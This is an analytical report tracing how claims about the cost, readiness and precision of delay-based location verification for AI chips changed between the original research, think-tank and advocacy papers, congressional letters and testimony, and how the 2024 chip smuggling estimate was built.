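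The research's own showcase example, a chip in central Tokyo, would be among those that fail the strictest version of the test. At 300 kilometers per millisecond, a reply that takes 4.665 milliseconds allows for a distance of 1,400 kilometers. Shanghai is within that distance, so the test could not show that the chip was outside China.

A chip can fail the check without having been smuggled. If half of all legitimate chips fail, the results do little to help an agency decide where to send its few investigators. Brass and Aarne suggested measuring the usual delays between servers and allowing for them, which would clear more legitimate chips, and they said the problem needed further work before anyone could implement the scheme.

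But allowing for the usual delays would let an owner with an unusually direct private connection make a chip appear closer to the server than it was. The researchers found that earlier studies mostly assumed this wouldn't happen, often without saying so, and that nobody had calculated how large the effect could be. Regulators would have to choose between a strict limit that is very hard to cheat but fails many honest owners, and a looser one that fails fewer of them but is easier to cheat. The right limit depends on how the chips respond in real data centers, but the timings in the report came from ordinary servers.

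Owners might also interfere with only some of the signals, or someone might break into the landmark servers and falsify the results. In academic tests that Brass and Aarne cite, manipulation shifted a device's apparent position by hundreds of kilometers.

Brass and Aarne thought the value of an imperfect location check depended on who owned the chips, and they borrowed three categories of owner from the CNAS report. "Minimally adversarial" owners, such as American technology companies, would spend little on cheating and be very afraid of discovery. "Covertly adversarial" owners, such as shell companies, would spend much more but still want to avoid discovery. "Openly adversarial" owners, such as hostile governments, would not care about being discovered. Brass and Aarne judged that an imperfect check would be enough to deter the first group and "probably" the second, because it is hard to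 keep a false location consistent all the time. For the third group, it would mainly raise the cost of cheating and occasionally detect it.

They also conceded that the feature was "likely to be circumventable by motivated and sophisticated adversaries". They compared it to a spam filter, which people keep because it stops clumsy attempts. This is a good argument for using the feature to help investigators decide whom to visit first, but a much weaker reason to trust a chip held by a questionable buyer, since professional smugglers are the kind of adversary likely to get around it.

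### What the million dollars would buy

In an "extremely tentative" footnote, Brass and Aarne estimate that a landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 initially, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-center fees and maintenance. Over three years, each server would cost $7,500 to $22,500. "Several dozen" could mean 36 or 50.

| Number of servers | Three years at the low prices | Three years at the high prices |
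|---|---|---|
| 36 | $270,000 | $810,000 |
| 50 | $375,000 | $1,125,000 |

Most of this range is below $1 million, so "likely" in the summary is fair for the servers alone. At the high prices, the total exceeds $1 million at 45 servers. The summary also includes maintaining the system for "several years", and at the high prices even 36 servers would bring the total above $1 million in the fourth year. The footnote also seems inconsistent with the sentence it is attached to, which calls buying and installing the servers "likely the most expensive and complicated part". On these figures, running the servers for three years costs at least four times as much as setting them up.

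The bigger issue is that the footnote leaves out other costs, including wages. One engineer on $100,000 a year would cost more over three years than 36 servers at the low prices. Someone would have to write the software for the chips and the servers, and design the system of keys and challenges, which the report describes only in outline. Nvidia and other chip designers would have to build, test and distribute the firmware update. Brass and Aarne also recommended a central register of chips, as Yonadav Shavit had in 2023. The register would need staff, as would investigations of chips that fail their checks.

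The estimate is reasonable as a rough price for a few dozen servers, but the summary describes it as the price of "a solution of this kind", which most readers would take to mean a working system.

### The summary and the other thirty-six pages

Brass and Aarne acknowledge "discussion and input" from nine people and a copyeditor's help, but they mention no formal review. Three of the nine, Fist, Kulp and Lennart Heim, had just co-written the January reports, so they were well placed to spot a technical error but were not outsiders to the idea.

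Brass and Aarne called their work an "initial introduction" to the subject, and specialists have mostly treated it as one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, calls it an overview "for a general audience". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a July 2024 survey, still lists "How can the location of AI hardware be verified?" as a research question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the IAPS and CNAS reports and rates the feasibility of timing-based tracking as high, but gives a time frame of two to four years.

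Someone who read only the one-page executive summary would have come away more confident than someone who read the full report. The summary ties the main finding to export controls, says that timing is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and mentions that the report discusses "obstacles". But it does not separate the narrow problem from the general one that the researchers left unsolved, and it omits the possible failure rate and the admission that capable owners could probably get around the check.

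The report repeats many of the caveats in a longer summary a page or two later, and it ends with a list of unsettled questions. Nobody had decided whether the chip companies or an agency such as BIS would do the checking, or what oversight would protect civil liberties. The legal obstacles in the United States and abroad were unexplored. It was also unclear how many servers were needed, where they should go, and whether anyone could safely operate one in a country that might tamper with it. Brass and Aarne also asked whether regulators could learn to detect the private connections that make a chip look closer than it is.

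The conclusion comes directly after this list: "our findings clearly indicate that it seems both feasible and relatively cheap". "Clearly indicate" is firm and "seems" is a hedge, and a later author could quote either half. The two parts of the report are consistent if "feasible" means that regulators could soon have an imperfect way of flagging suspicious chips. The body of the report supports that claim, but the summary doesn't explain that "feasible" means only this.

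IAPS itself was the first to repeat the report's claims. Its web page for the report reprints most of the executive summary, including the main finding and the $1 million figure, but leaves out the two sentences that compare timing with GPS and warn that timing is much less precise.

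## Where did the caveats go in later reports and advocacy papers?

From December 2024, other writers took up three claims about locating AI chips: that a system would cost less than $1 million, that it is ready to use, and that it can place a chip within a certain distance. CNAS made all three in some form that month. A technical document then explained in seven steps how to build what Brass and Aarne had proposed. It has the same title as their report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, but names no author or publisher, so readers have to judge it by its references. It is also undated, but it cites the CNAS paper, so it must be later. Its writers interviewed seven professors, some of whose research they cite, and added that the text does not represent the professors' views.

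*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), a preprint on AI and national security, argued that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. In May, less than two weeks after the Chip Security Act reached the Senate, the online magazine AI Frontiers explained location verification to general readers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The same year, Burga, a co-author of the CNAS paper, drafted a regulation around the technique in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

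Campaigners for the bill also made the claims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports the bill on three undated pages, including *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. The American Security Fund (ASF) and GeoComply published their paper in February 2026. Dorsey (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the case for the bill in May in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Meanwhile, researchers kept citing the cost estimate, first in a preprint, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and then in a guide for policymakers by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

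The grades below apply to the words quoted, not to whole documents.

| Claim | Date | Document | Wording | Source given | Claim strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | May 2024 | Brass and Aarne | "would likely cost less than $1,000,000" | Own calculation | Feasible, hedged |
| Cost | Dec. 2024 | CNAS | "could be implemented with less than $1 million of investment" | Brass and Aarne | Feasible, hedged |
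| Cost | 2025 | Transformer | "might cost less than a million dollars to roll out" | IAPS research | Feasible, hedged |
| Cost | April 2026 | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | "below $1,000,000 over several years" | Brass and Aarne | Feasible |
| Cost | Aug. 2026 | Avellar and Grunewald | "under $1 million for firmware development" | Brass and Aarne | Feasible |
| Readiness | May 2024 | Brass and Aarne | "seems both feasible"; "several open questions left to solve" | Own analysis | Feasible with open problems |
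| Readiness | Dec. 2024 | CNAS | "implementable immediately" | None beside the claim | Feasible |
| Readiness | After Dec. 2024 | Unsigned document | "practical, implementable solution" | Brass and Aarne | Feasible |
| Readiness | March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | "achievable through firmware updates" | None beside the claim | Feasible |
| Readiness | May 2025 | AI Frontiers | "would only need to issue a firmware update" | Interview with an engineer | Feasible |
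| Readiness | 2025 | Burga | "can be implemented with little delay" | None beside the claim | Feasible |
| Readiness | July 2025 or later | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | "Proven Technology" | Nvidia; prototypes | Already available |
| Readiness | Feb. 2026 | ASF and GeoComply | "Existing Location Verification Technology" | None beside the claim | Already available |
| Readiness | May 2026 | Dorsey | "already feasible" | Demonstration on H100 chips | Feasible |
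| Precision | May 2024 | Brass and Aarne | "~10km-~1,000km" | Earlier research | Feasible, wide range |
| Precision | After Dec. 2024 | Unsigned document | "median error under 100km" | Kohls and Diaz, 2022 | Feasible, pending tests |
| Precision | March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | "within tens to hundreds of kilometers" | None beside the claim | Feasible, range |
| Precision | May 2025 | AI Frontiers | "a rough estimate" | None beside the claim | Feasible, hedged |
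| Precision | 2025 | Burga | "tens to hundreds of miles" | None beside the claim | Feasible, range |
| Precision | July 2025 or later | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | "within ~50 miles" | None beside the claim | Feasible, one figure |
| Precision | May 2026 | Dorsey | "country-level precision" | None beside the claim | Feasible |

### What the million dollars came to cover

Brass and Aarne had already left the word "tentative" out of their own summary before CNAS cited the figure, so the biggest loss of caution happened inside the original report. CNAS did change the description of what the money covers. The original figure includes setting up the system and maintaining it for several years, while CNAS wrote of an "investment", which sounds like a one-time expense with running costs to follow.

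CNAS also quoted Brass and Aarne's judgment that the idea "seems both feasible and relatively cheap". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the same sentence, but starts the quotation after "seems" and writes "are" instead. It also omits "likely" from the statement about cost. These changes would lead readers to think that Brass and Aarne were more certain than they were. The preprint's own rating is more careful, classing software-based methods as near-term but versions with strong tamper resistance as still requiring research.

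The figure's meaning changed most when it went from being the price of a whole system to the price of one part. Transformer had already applied it to the firmware update alone. Avellar and Grunewald then put firmware development at under $1 million and added $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, citing Brass and Aarne for both. But Brass and Aarne never priced the firmware, and they expected each server to cost at most $6,500 a year to run. Their range for the servers, $2.5 million to $12.5 million, matches the separate IAPS estimate that Transformer reported.

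Over three years, the servers alone would now cost $7.5 million to $37.5 million, at least seven times the original limit for all costs. That is still little money for Nvidia, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, and their figure may well be more realistic. Grunewald works at IAPS and may have cited the wrong IAPS document. The citation error matters because the footnote makes a much higher estimate look like the old one.

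Campaigners mostly left out the cost estimate, the weakest number in the original research. The Action Fund, ASF and GeoComply, and Dorsey give no dollar figure for the system, and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank that supports the bill, writes only that "low-cost" methods already exist. The public campaign relied much more on the claim that the technology was ready.

### From "the near future" to "proven"

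Brass and Aarne wrote in May 2024 that chip companies could adopt a software-only method "in the near future". Seven months later, CNAS advised policymakers to look for mechanisms that were "implementable immediately" and gave country-level location verification as its example. CNAS gave no endnote for that phrase and cited no new test of the method. The nearest support is in the appendix, which mentions an Nvidia tool that lets a chip prove its identity. But the documentation CNAS cites for the tool dates from February 2024, before Brass and Aarne published, and they had already suggested using the chips' security features in this way.

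CNAS can answer that it was only restating Brass and Aarne's advice. They had called the anti-smuggling version "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible", and the term "country-level" limits CNAS's claim to that narrower use. On this reading, CNAS mainly dropped the word "probably". That seems a fair defense of the recommendation, but a mechanism can be worth adding soon even if it isn't ready today.

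The CNAS paper also includes caveats of its own. Right after the recommendation, it warns that rushing mechanisms out without research and testing could force a choice between security and usability. At the end of the appendix, after describing five kinds of mechanism, the researchers concede that some of those they favor "may turn out to be ineffective or counterproductive", so they do not strongly advocate any particular design. This admission is unusually frank, but it appears far from the words "implementable immediately" and covers the whole list, so readers can't tell how far it applies to location verification.

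Burga turned the claim of readiness into a deadline. Under his draft regulation, the yearly limit on AI chips that a firm in certain countries could import without a license would fall from 1,700 to 200, but chips with approved security features would keep the higher limit. Location verification would qualify 60 days after the rule came out, and features that throttle a misused chip would qualify after ten months. Burga designed the rule to do little harm if the technology disappointed. He argued that even if smugglers learned to defeat the approved features, exports would be no less restricted than before. Such a policy requires much less confidence in the technology than one that relaxes controls on the assumption that it works.

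The unsigned document has a confident summary but describes practical problems further down. One that is missing from Brass and Aarne's report is that most AI chips cannot run the exchange with a landmark server by themselves, so an ordinary processor has to do it for them. The designers must stop that processor from copying the chip's credentials, or it could answer from one place while the AI chip worked in another. The writers also advise thoroughly validating the system before throttling any chip that fails a check.

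In the IAPS and CNAS versions, a firmware update lets a chip respond to a server, and people decide what to do with the result. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted chips that would detect that they had crossed a border and disable themselves, and wrote that firmware updates could achieve this too. CNAS had warned in an endnote that automatic throttling by the chip would take "a much greater level of on-chip hardware security". The extra security would be needed because the owner of a smuggled chip could try to tamper with the mechanism that restricts it, rather than having to fool a distant server's clock.

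They also listed adding geolocation to firmware as a "tame" problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and a clear test of success, in contrast to "wicked" problems such as enforcing export controls. Enforcement is probably harder, but the test of success for geolocation isn't so clear either, since someone has to decide how many honest owners may fail the check. In a short paragraph on limitations, they wrote that firmware features would not provide perfect security or replace export controls.

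Two months later, an AI Frontiers article restored some of the lost caveats. It accurately described the Schmidt report as having "argued for" this kind of approach, and did not treat it as a test. It warned that chips that disable themselves might need more extensive changes to be secure. On whether someone could remove the secret key from the chip, it quoted an expert who said the key was small and hard to reach, but the article added that a motivated attacker might try anyway. Its headline is a question, and the text says location verification "isn't a silver bullet", partly because BIS lacks the staff to follow up on what it finds.

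The claim of readiness changes most in a heading in the Action Fund's explainer, "Location Verification Is Proven Technology". The points under it are that Nvidia agrees it could build such a system, that the chips already have the necessary security features, and that working prototypes "confirm feasibility". These points support the word "feasible", but "proven" is a stronger claim. So is a further line that calls the method "secure and widely deployed" without giving an example of a deployment. The Action Fund's endorsement of the bill repeats the heading's wording in its text, as "a proven technology that can deploy at scale".

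In the myths and facts section on the third page of its document, the Action Fund answers trade associations that want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" first. It calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. That is a good reply to a demand for global proof, but a weaker one to a request for a step between a prototype and a worldwide rule, such as a trial in ten data centers across Southeast Asia with published results on how many compliant chips wrongly fail.

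The case for not waiting also depends on the scale of smuggling. The Action Fund says smugglers brought an estimated 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and gives no range. AI Frontiers had reported a forthcoming CNAS estimate of 100,000 for the same year, but said the true number could be from tens of thousands to one million.

The Action Fund claimed less than Hendrycks and colleagues in one respect. It promised only that the software would report a chip's location, and stressed that the software could not switch the chip off. This narrower proposal is easier to defend as a simple software update.

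ASF and GeoComply put "Existing Location Verification Technology" in their subtitle, but in the text they call the method "technically challenging" because indirect cables, congestion and data-center equipment all add delay. They cite the financial sector as a precedent, since US sanctions officials recommend that companies there use geolocation data to identify customers in forbidden countries. However, they also explain that the satellite positioning that works for phones and laptops will not work for AI chips. The bill's supporters therefore have a different technology in mind for chips from the existing one in that precedent.

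Dorsey opens and closes with a similar comparison, saying that if Americans can track pizzas and Ubers, they can track chips. But unlike a delivery driver whose phone reports its position by GPS, a smuggler has a strong reason to falsify the location. The body of the article is more precise, and "already feasible" is a weaker claim than "proven".

In August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still classed delay-based verification as "novel", meaning that nobody yet used it to verify export controls but existing technology would allow it. They rated its likely effectiveness as high. In November, *5G CATS* (2026), a preprint proposing a rival method based on mobile networks, called ping-based verification "the state of the art", which can mean only that it is the best method so far.

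### How precise does it have to be?

The precision of this method depends on how close the nearest server is and how directly the signal travels, so Brass and Aarne gave a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometers. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote "tens to hundreds of kilometers", which leaves out the worst cases. Burga wrote "tens to hundreds of miles", which is closer to the original, since 1,000 kilometers is about 620 miles. Neither gives a source beside the figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites Brass and Aarne but gives only the phrase "relatively low precision" instead of a range.

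Only the unsigned document adds measurements. One study it cites located computers in Europe to within about 100 kilometers, using 80 servers drawn from a network of 3,500. Another achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 servers. This is evidence that Brass and Aarne's report did not include, but the studies located computers on the internet, not AI chips in data centers. A median error under 100 kilometers also means that up to half of the estimates could be off by more than that. Europe and the United States have dense, direct networks, while much of the smuggling passes through Southeast Asia. The document acknowledges that accuracy depends on the region and "requires empirical validation".

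The precision claim changed most on the Action Fund's page of myths and facts, where the range became "within ~50 miles". The page gives no source for the figure. Fifty miles is 80 kilometers, so the figure may come from the European result, but that is a guess. Further down, the page drops the "~" and refers to "a 50-mile radius". By Brass and Aarne's formula, a single server could confirm that a chip was within 50 miles only if the signal took 0.4 milliseconds or less each way. In their example, the server in Osaka could show only that the chip in Tokyo was within 933 kilometers, or 580 miles. More servers would narrow the range, but someone would have to install them near every large data center.

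The best defense of all these writers is that catching smugglers doesn't require such precision. CNAS gives the example of a server in Australia checking chips sold to Indonesia, which lies between Australia and China. If a chip replies fast enough to show that it is closer to the server than China is, it can't be in China, and an error of several hundred kilometers makes no difference. AI Frontiers, Dorsey and the unsigned document all rely on the same argument, which is convincing for most of the world but also makes the 50-mile figure unnecessary.

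The defense is weaker near China's borders. Qingdao is only about 600 kilometers from Seoul, and Taiwan is much closer to the mainland. The unsigned document recommends extra servers in such places and perhaps secure satellite positioning for data centers close to a border.

"Country-level" can also mean two things. CNAS uses it to mean showing that a chip is not in China. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the method could tell whether a chip "is in the correct country", and AI Frontiers wrote that it could tell whether a chip was still in the country that imported it. Both of these tasks are harder. Singapore is about 300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur and much closer to the Malaysian border, so a system with an error of hundreds of kilometers could not detect a chip's move between the two countries. It could still show that the chip had not gone on to China, and keeping chips out of China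 is the main purpose of the export controls. The argument from country-level accuracy therefore supports using such a system to rule out China, but not to confirm that each chip is in its licensed location.

### The caveat about private connections

Later documents kept general disclaimers more often than specific ones. Dorsey grants that "perfect security may be impossible", and Burga says that no security measure is completely foolproof. Neither statement explains how the system might fail. Brass and Aarne's guess that the strictest test might fail more than half of honest chips is much more useful, but CNAS, the Action Fund, ASF and GeoComply, and Dorsey all leave it out. The unsigned document says only that inaccurate estimates occur "occasionally" and recommends repeating the test over hours or days.

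The same happened to a warning about cheating. Brass and Aarne warned that a fast private connection could make a chip seem closer to a server than it was. The unsigned document kept this warning but called such attacks "theoretically possible" and costly. Burga listed two ways to defeat the system, taking chips offline and forging their replies, but did not mention private connections. ASF and GeoComply then called it "physically impossible to make a chip appear closer" than it is. Dorsey wrote that attackers "can only add delays to signals and not reduce them".

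Those statements are true under the strictest version of the test, in which regulators assume that every signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. ASF and GeoComply's example of a chip licensed for Malaysia and a server in Singapore is also sound. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so even a radio signal would need more than six milliseconds to get there. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could reply much sooner than a chip in China, even if the chip in China used a private connection.

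The strictest test also wrongly fails the most chips. To reduce these failures, the unsigned document recommends that the servers measure the delays between one another, and that the maximum distance for each delay be set so that about 95 percent of the measurements fall within it. This calibrated test clears more honest owners and is more precise. But about one measurement in twenty falls outside the supposed maximum even when nobody is cheating, and an unusually fast connection can now help a cheat. Unless there is a server close by, regulators can't have both the precision of the calibrated test and the security of the strict one. The bill's supporters claimed both. The Action Fund promised 50 miles, while ASF and GeoComply promised that nobody could fake a shorter distance.

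In August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald restated the warning in full. They wrote that owners can evade the method by slowing a chip's replies or by using private fiber to make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and that someone who took over a landmark server could falsify the results. They suggested a register of chips and more servers near high-risk countries to make this harder. They added that the method cannot detect chips that smugglers divert during shipping or storage, because a chip can reply only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. The earlier advocacy papers had not mentioned this limitation.

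## What happened to the claims in hearings, letters and official reports?

On June 27, 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about American plans to supply AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and other partners. He signed as chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The second of his eight recommendations was to "require city- or state-level location reporting for advanced chips". Its footnote cites one source, the AI Frontiers article on location verification, which describes estimating a chip's position only precisely enough to identify a country.

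Confirming which city a chip is in is much harder than confirming which country it is in. Abu Dhabi and Dubai are about 130 kilometers apart, so by Brass and Aarne's formula a landmark server in Abu Dhabi could rule out Dubai only if the signal took less than 0.65 milliseconds each way. China's nearest border is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so any signal that took less than 10 milliseconds each way would rule out China. Moolenaar's stated worry was that chips would reach China, and the precision requested in the letter was roughly fifteen times what was needed to check for that.

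The letter can be read more charitably, but an official who relied on it would still have thought that Congress had a more precise method in mind than it did. "State" can mean a country, though after "city" most Americans would take it to mean a US state. "Reporting" is also weaker than verification, since an owner can write the name of a city on a form and leave the regulator to check only the country. And the footnote follows a sentence about the policy's benefits, so Moolenaar's staff may have meant the article to support only that sentence. But the recommendation begins "As proposed in the bipartisan Chip Security Act", a bill Moolenaar helped lead in the House, and the bill's clause on location verification calls for "feasible and appropriate" techniques without mentioning cities.

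The letter put a chairman's authority behind the claim but did not oblige Lutnick to act. It also included the confident prediction that location reporting "will enable proactive export control enforcement". Two days earlier, a representative of an advocacy group had urged the same committee to pass the Chip Security Act and another bill. Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025) summarized the representative's argument that the bills "could help" keep American AI technology out of China's hands.

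### "Readily available"

The earliest claims in Congress were the firmest. On May 5, 2025, three days before the Chip Security Act reached the Senate, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported Representative Bill Foster's plans for a bill of his own. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said that the technology to track chips after their sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. CNAS had written five months earlier that the core function "could already be available" in an Nvidia tool. Foster may have had that in mind, but the article gives no source for his statement.

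According to Reuters, independent technical experts agreed with Foster. The article doesn't name them or say how many there were, so readers can't tell whether they were the same people who wrote the original research. The one expert it quotes by name is Fist, the co-author of the CNAS paper whom Brass and Aarne had thanked for input. Fist claimed less than Foster did, repeating the narrow claim from the original research along with its limits. He said that tracking would give a general, country-level location, and that BIS could use it to separate the chips that were probably where they should be from "ones that warrant further investigation".

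Two people with direct knowledge also told the reporters that Google tracks its own AI chips, and others, across its data centers for security. This suggests that a company can track chips on a large scale, which none of the think-tank reports had shown. But Google is checking equipment in its own network and has no reason to deceive itself, whereas verifying exported chips is hard mainly because their owner may want to cheat. The article says in a single sentence that the technology "already exists" and that nobody has put it into broad use.

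Foster's allies differed on how ready location verification was. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the select committee, called it "one creative solution we should explore", while Moolenaar said that "the technology to do it already exists". Foster himself still had a question for the chip companies: "How would you actually implement this?"

Ten days later, Foster and seven colleagues introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act. In Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), he said, "I know that we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. This is a bigger claim than the first, because a location check can reveal that a chip may have been diverted but can't stop anyone from using it. Foster had also wanted chips that would not start without a valid license, which the earlier article described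 as more complex to build.

Foster knows more about chip design than almost anyone else in Congress, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he gave reporters his judgment without any test results they could check. By May 2025 the claim had therefore reached the top of the four-step scale in Congress, only a year after Brass and Aarne published their list of unsolved problems.

### Caution returns, in places

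The House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chairs, had supported location verification since April 2025, when it published an investigation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The committee recommended that BIS refuse export licenses for restricted chips going to high-risk countries unless the chips could verify their location. The recommendation has no footnote and does not discuss whether companies could comply. In the committee's *Moolenaar* (2025), a November press release about a new smuggling indictment, Moolenaar says the bill "will safeguard our cutting-edge technology" and require location verification to prevent smuggling.

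In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a longer report on how China obtains American AI technology. Its wording was more careful, though the committee did not explain the change. The report still urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, but praised the bill for giving the Secretary of Commerce "flexibility to mandate whatever technical measures can reliably detect unlawful diversion". That recommendation names no technique and makes reliability a condition, so a method that wrongly failed half of all honest owners would be hard to justify under it.

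The White House had been cautious earlier. Transformer quotes the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. Agencies need to do very little to "explore" something, although the word "existing" implies that some of the features are already there. The stated aim was to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern", the narrow task that Brass and Aarne considered achievable. Moolenaar had sent a copy of his letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, a few weeks before the plan came out, but the passage quoted from the plan doesn't mention cities or states.

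The select committee was less careful with a claim about DeepSeek's chips. In its 2025 investigation, it said that DeepSeek's model appeared to run on Nvidia hardware and that the company reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently" restricted. It relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. But many of these chips may have been legal when they were bought. A Chinese company could legally buy A100s until October 2022, H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, had been off limits to Chinese buyers since their launch.

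A year later, the committee wrote that its investigation had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from "training on restricted Nvidia chips". It dropped the words "appeared", "reportedly" and "currently". By then, The Information had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and an unnamed senior administration official had confirmed this to Reuters. But that evidence concerned a later model, and the committee credited the finding to its own earlier report. The committee had also judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek copied the abilities of American models, and it repeated those words in the chapter on copying but not in the introduction.

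A committee report can include many notes, while speeches have none and letters have few. The notes in the 2026 report show how much Congress depends on think tanks. For instance, the committee took its comparison of American and Chinese chip production from the Institute for Progress, where Fist works. Another note appears to cite the wrong source. It supports a comparison of a Huawei chip with Nvidia's B30A by citing "Id.", the legal abbreviation for the source just before, but the preceding note cites an article on chip-design software and a study of China's drive for self-reliance in AI. The committee probably meant the Institute for Progress report, which it had cited two notes earlier.

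### What an oath covers

Written testimony can also bring a think tank's research into the official record. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Allen (2025) discussed what might have happened if the Biden administration had not blocked chip exports. He called one outcome "possible, perhaps even likely", an unusually exact hedge for a political setting. Allen works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and four consecutive notes cite the center's earlier publications. Senators can use these notes to check his reasoning, but they would need other sources for an outside opinion.

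The chip industry has changed its position on tracking more than anyone else. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly said it could not track its products after selling them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, however, said Nvidia had privately told him that tracking was feasible. The association's statement needs the same scrutiny as the supporters' claims. "Untested" was at least partly wrong by then, because Transformer had already described a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. "Potentially infeasible" is so hedged that almost no evidence could refute it.

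On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said Nvidia had built and deployed a tool named Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia had strengthened its policy on the tool that Monday. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company would require the tool's use by "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which are newer companies that rent out AI chips.

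This is stronger evidence than any think tank's statement that such a tool could exist, because it comes from the company that makes the chips. If Huang knew that Nvidia had not deployed the tool, saying under oath that it had would be a crime. But even in sworn testimony, the phrase "help detect" does not establish how well the tool works. A senator would still need to know how many chips run it, how often it reports the wrong country for an honest customer's chip, and whether a smuggler can switch it off.

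The risk of prosecution also encourages witnesses to hedge. Huang testified that it was "my belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them to China. This claim covers only his belief about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many of those customers were smugglers. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public about diversion, he said he had not thought that Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, was sending chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia "look at some of the boxes".

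In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, opens by declaring that "our national security was jeopardized" and promises to find out how. A few minutes later, he says "if national security was jeopardized". The evidence he mentions is "troubling reports" that American chips were reaching Chinese-owned companies. Someone could quote his first statement as a finding of the committee, although he was not testifying under oath and said the committee was only beginning "the quest for facts". The transcript comes with a warning that software produced it and that readers should check the video before citing it.

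### How many chips did smugglers take to China in 2024?

The most widely used figure for the scale of smuggling comes from a CNAS working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The highest plausible figure is dozens of times the lowest, so anyone who repeats only the median leaves out how uncertain the estimate is.

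Nobody had counted the smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist estimated the number with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range and records the total each time. They modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers. In the other, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order large numbers of chips for their own data centers and send some on to China.

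| Route | Unknown quantity | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Sellers of banned chips in China | 38 | 150 |
| Shell companies | Chips sold per seller each month | 17 | 1,000 |
| Cloud companies | Companies acting as fronts | 1 | 10 |
| Cloud companies | Chips ordered per company each year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cloud companies | Share of those chips sent to China | 40% | 99% |

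They gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

The result depends mostly on the second row of the table. The number of sellers has some support, since *The Wall Street Journal* found about 70 advertising online and verified 25 of them, and the researchers' search turned up a similar number. Sales per seller are much less certain, though news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. Grunewald and Fist used that average as the low end of their range because some reported deals were for 2,000 chips or more and the biggest smugglers may never advertise.

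A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Seventy sellers with 200 chips a year each would account for 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median. Seventy-five sellers with 130 chips a month each, figures near the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, would account for 117,000 a year. Most of the estimate therefore consists of sales that nobody had reported. Extrapolating from known cases is a reasonable way to estimate a hidden crime, and the researchers wrote that they had done this. They also warned that they had probably underestimated how hard smuggling is, because they had concentrated on the ways it could succeed.

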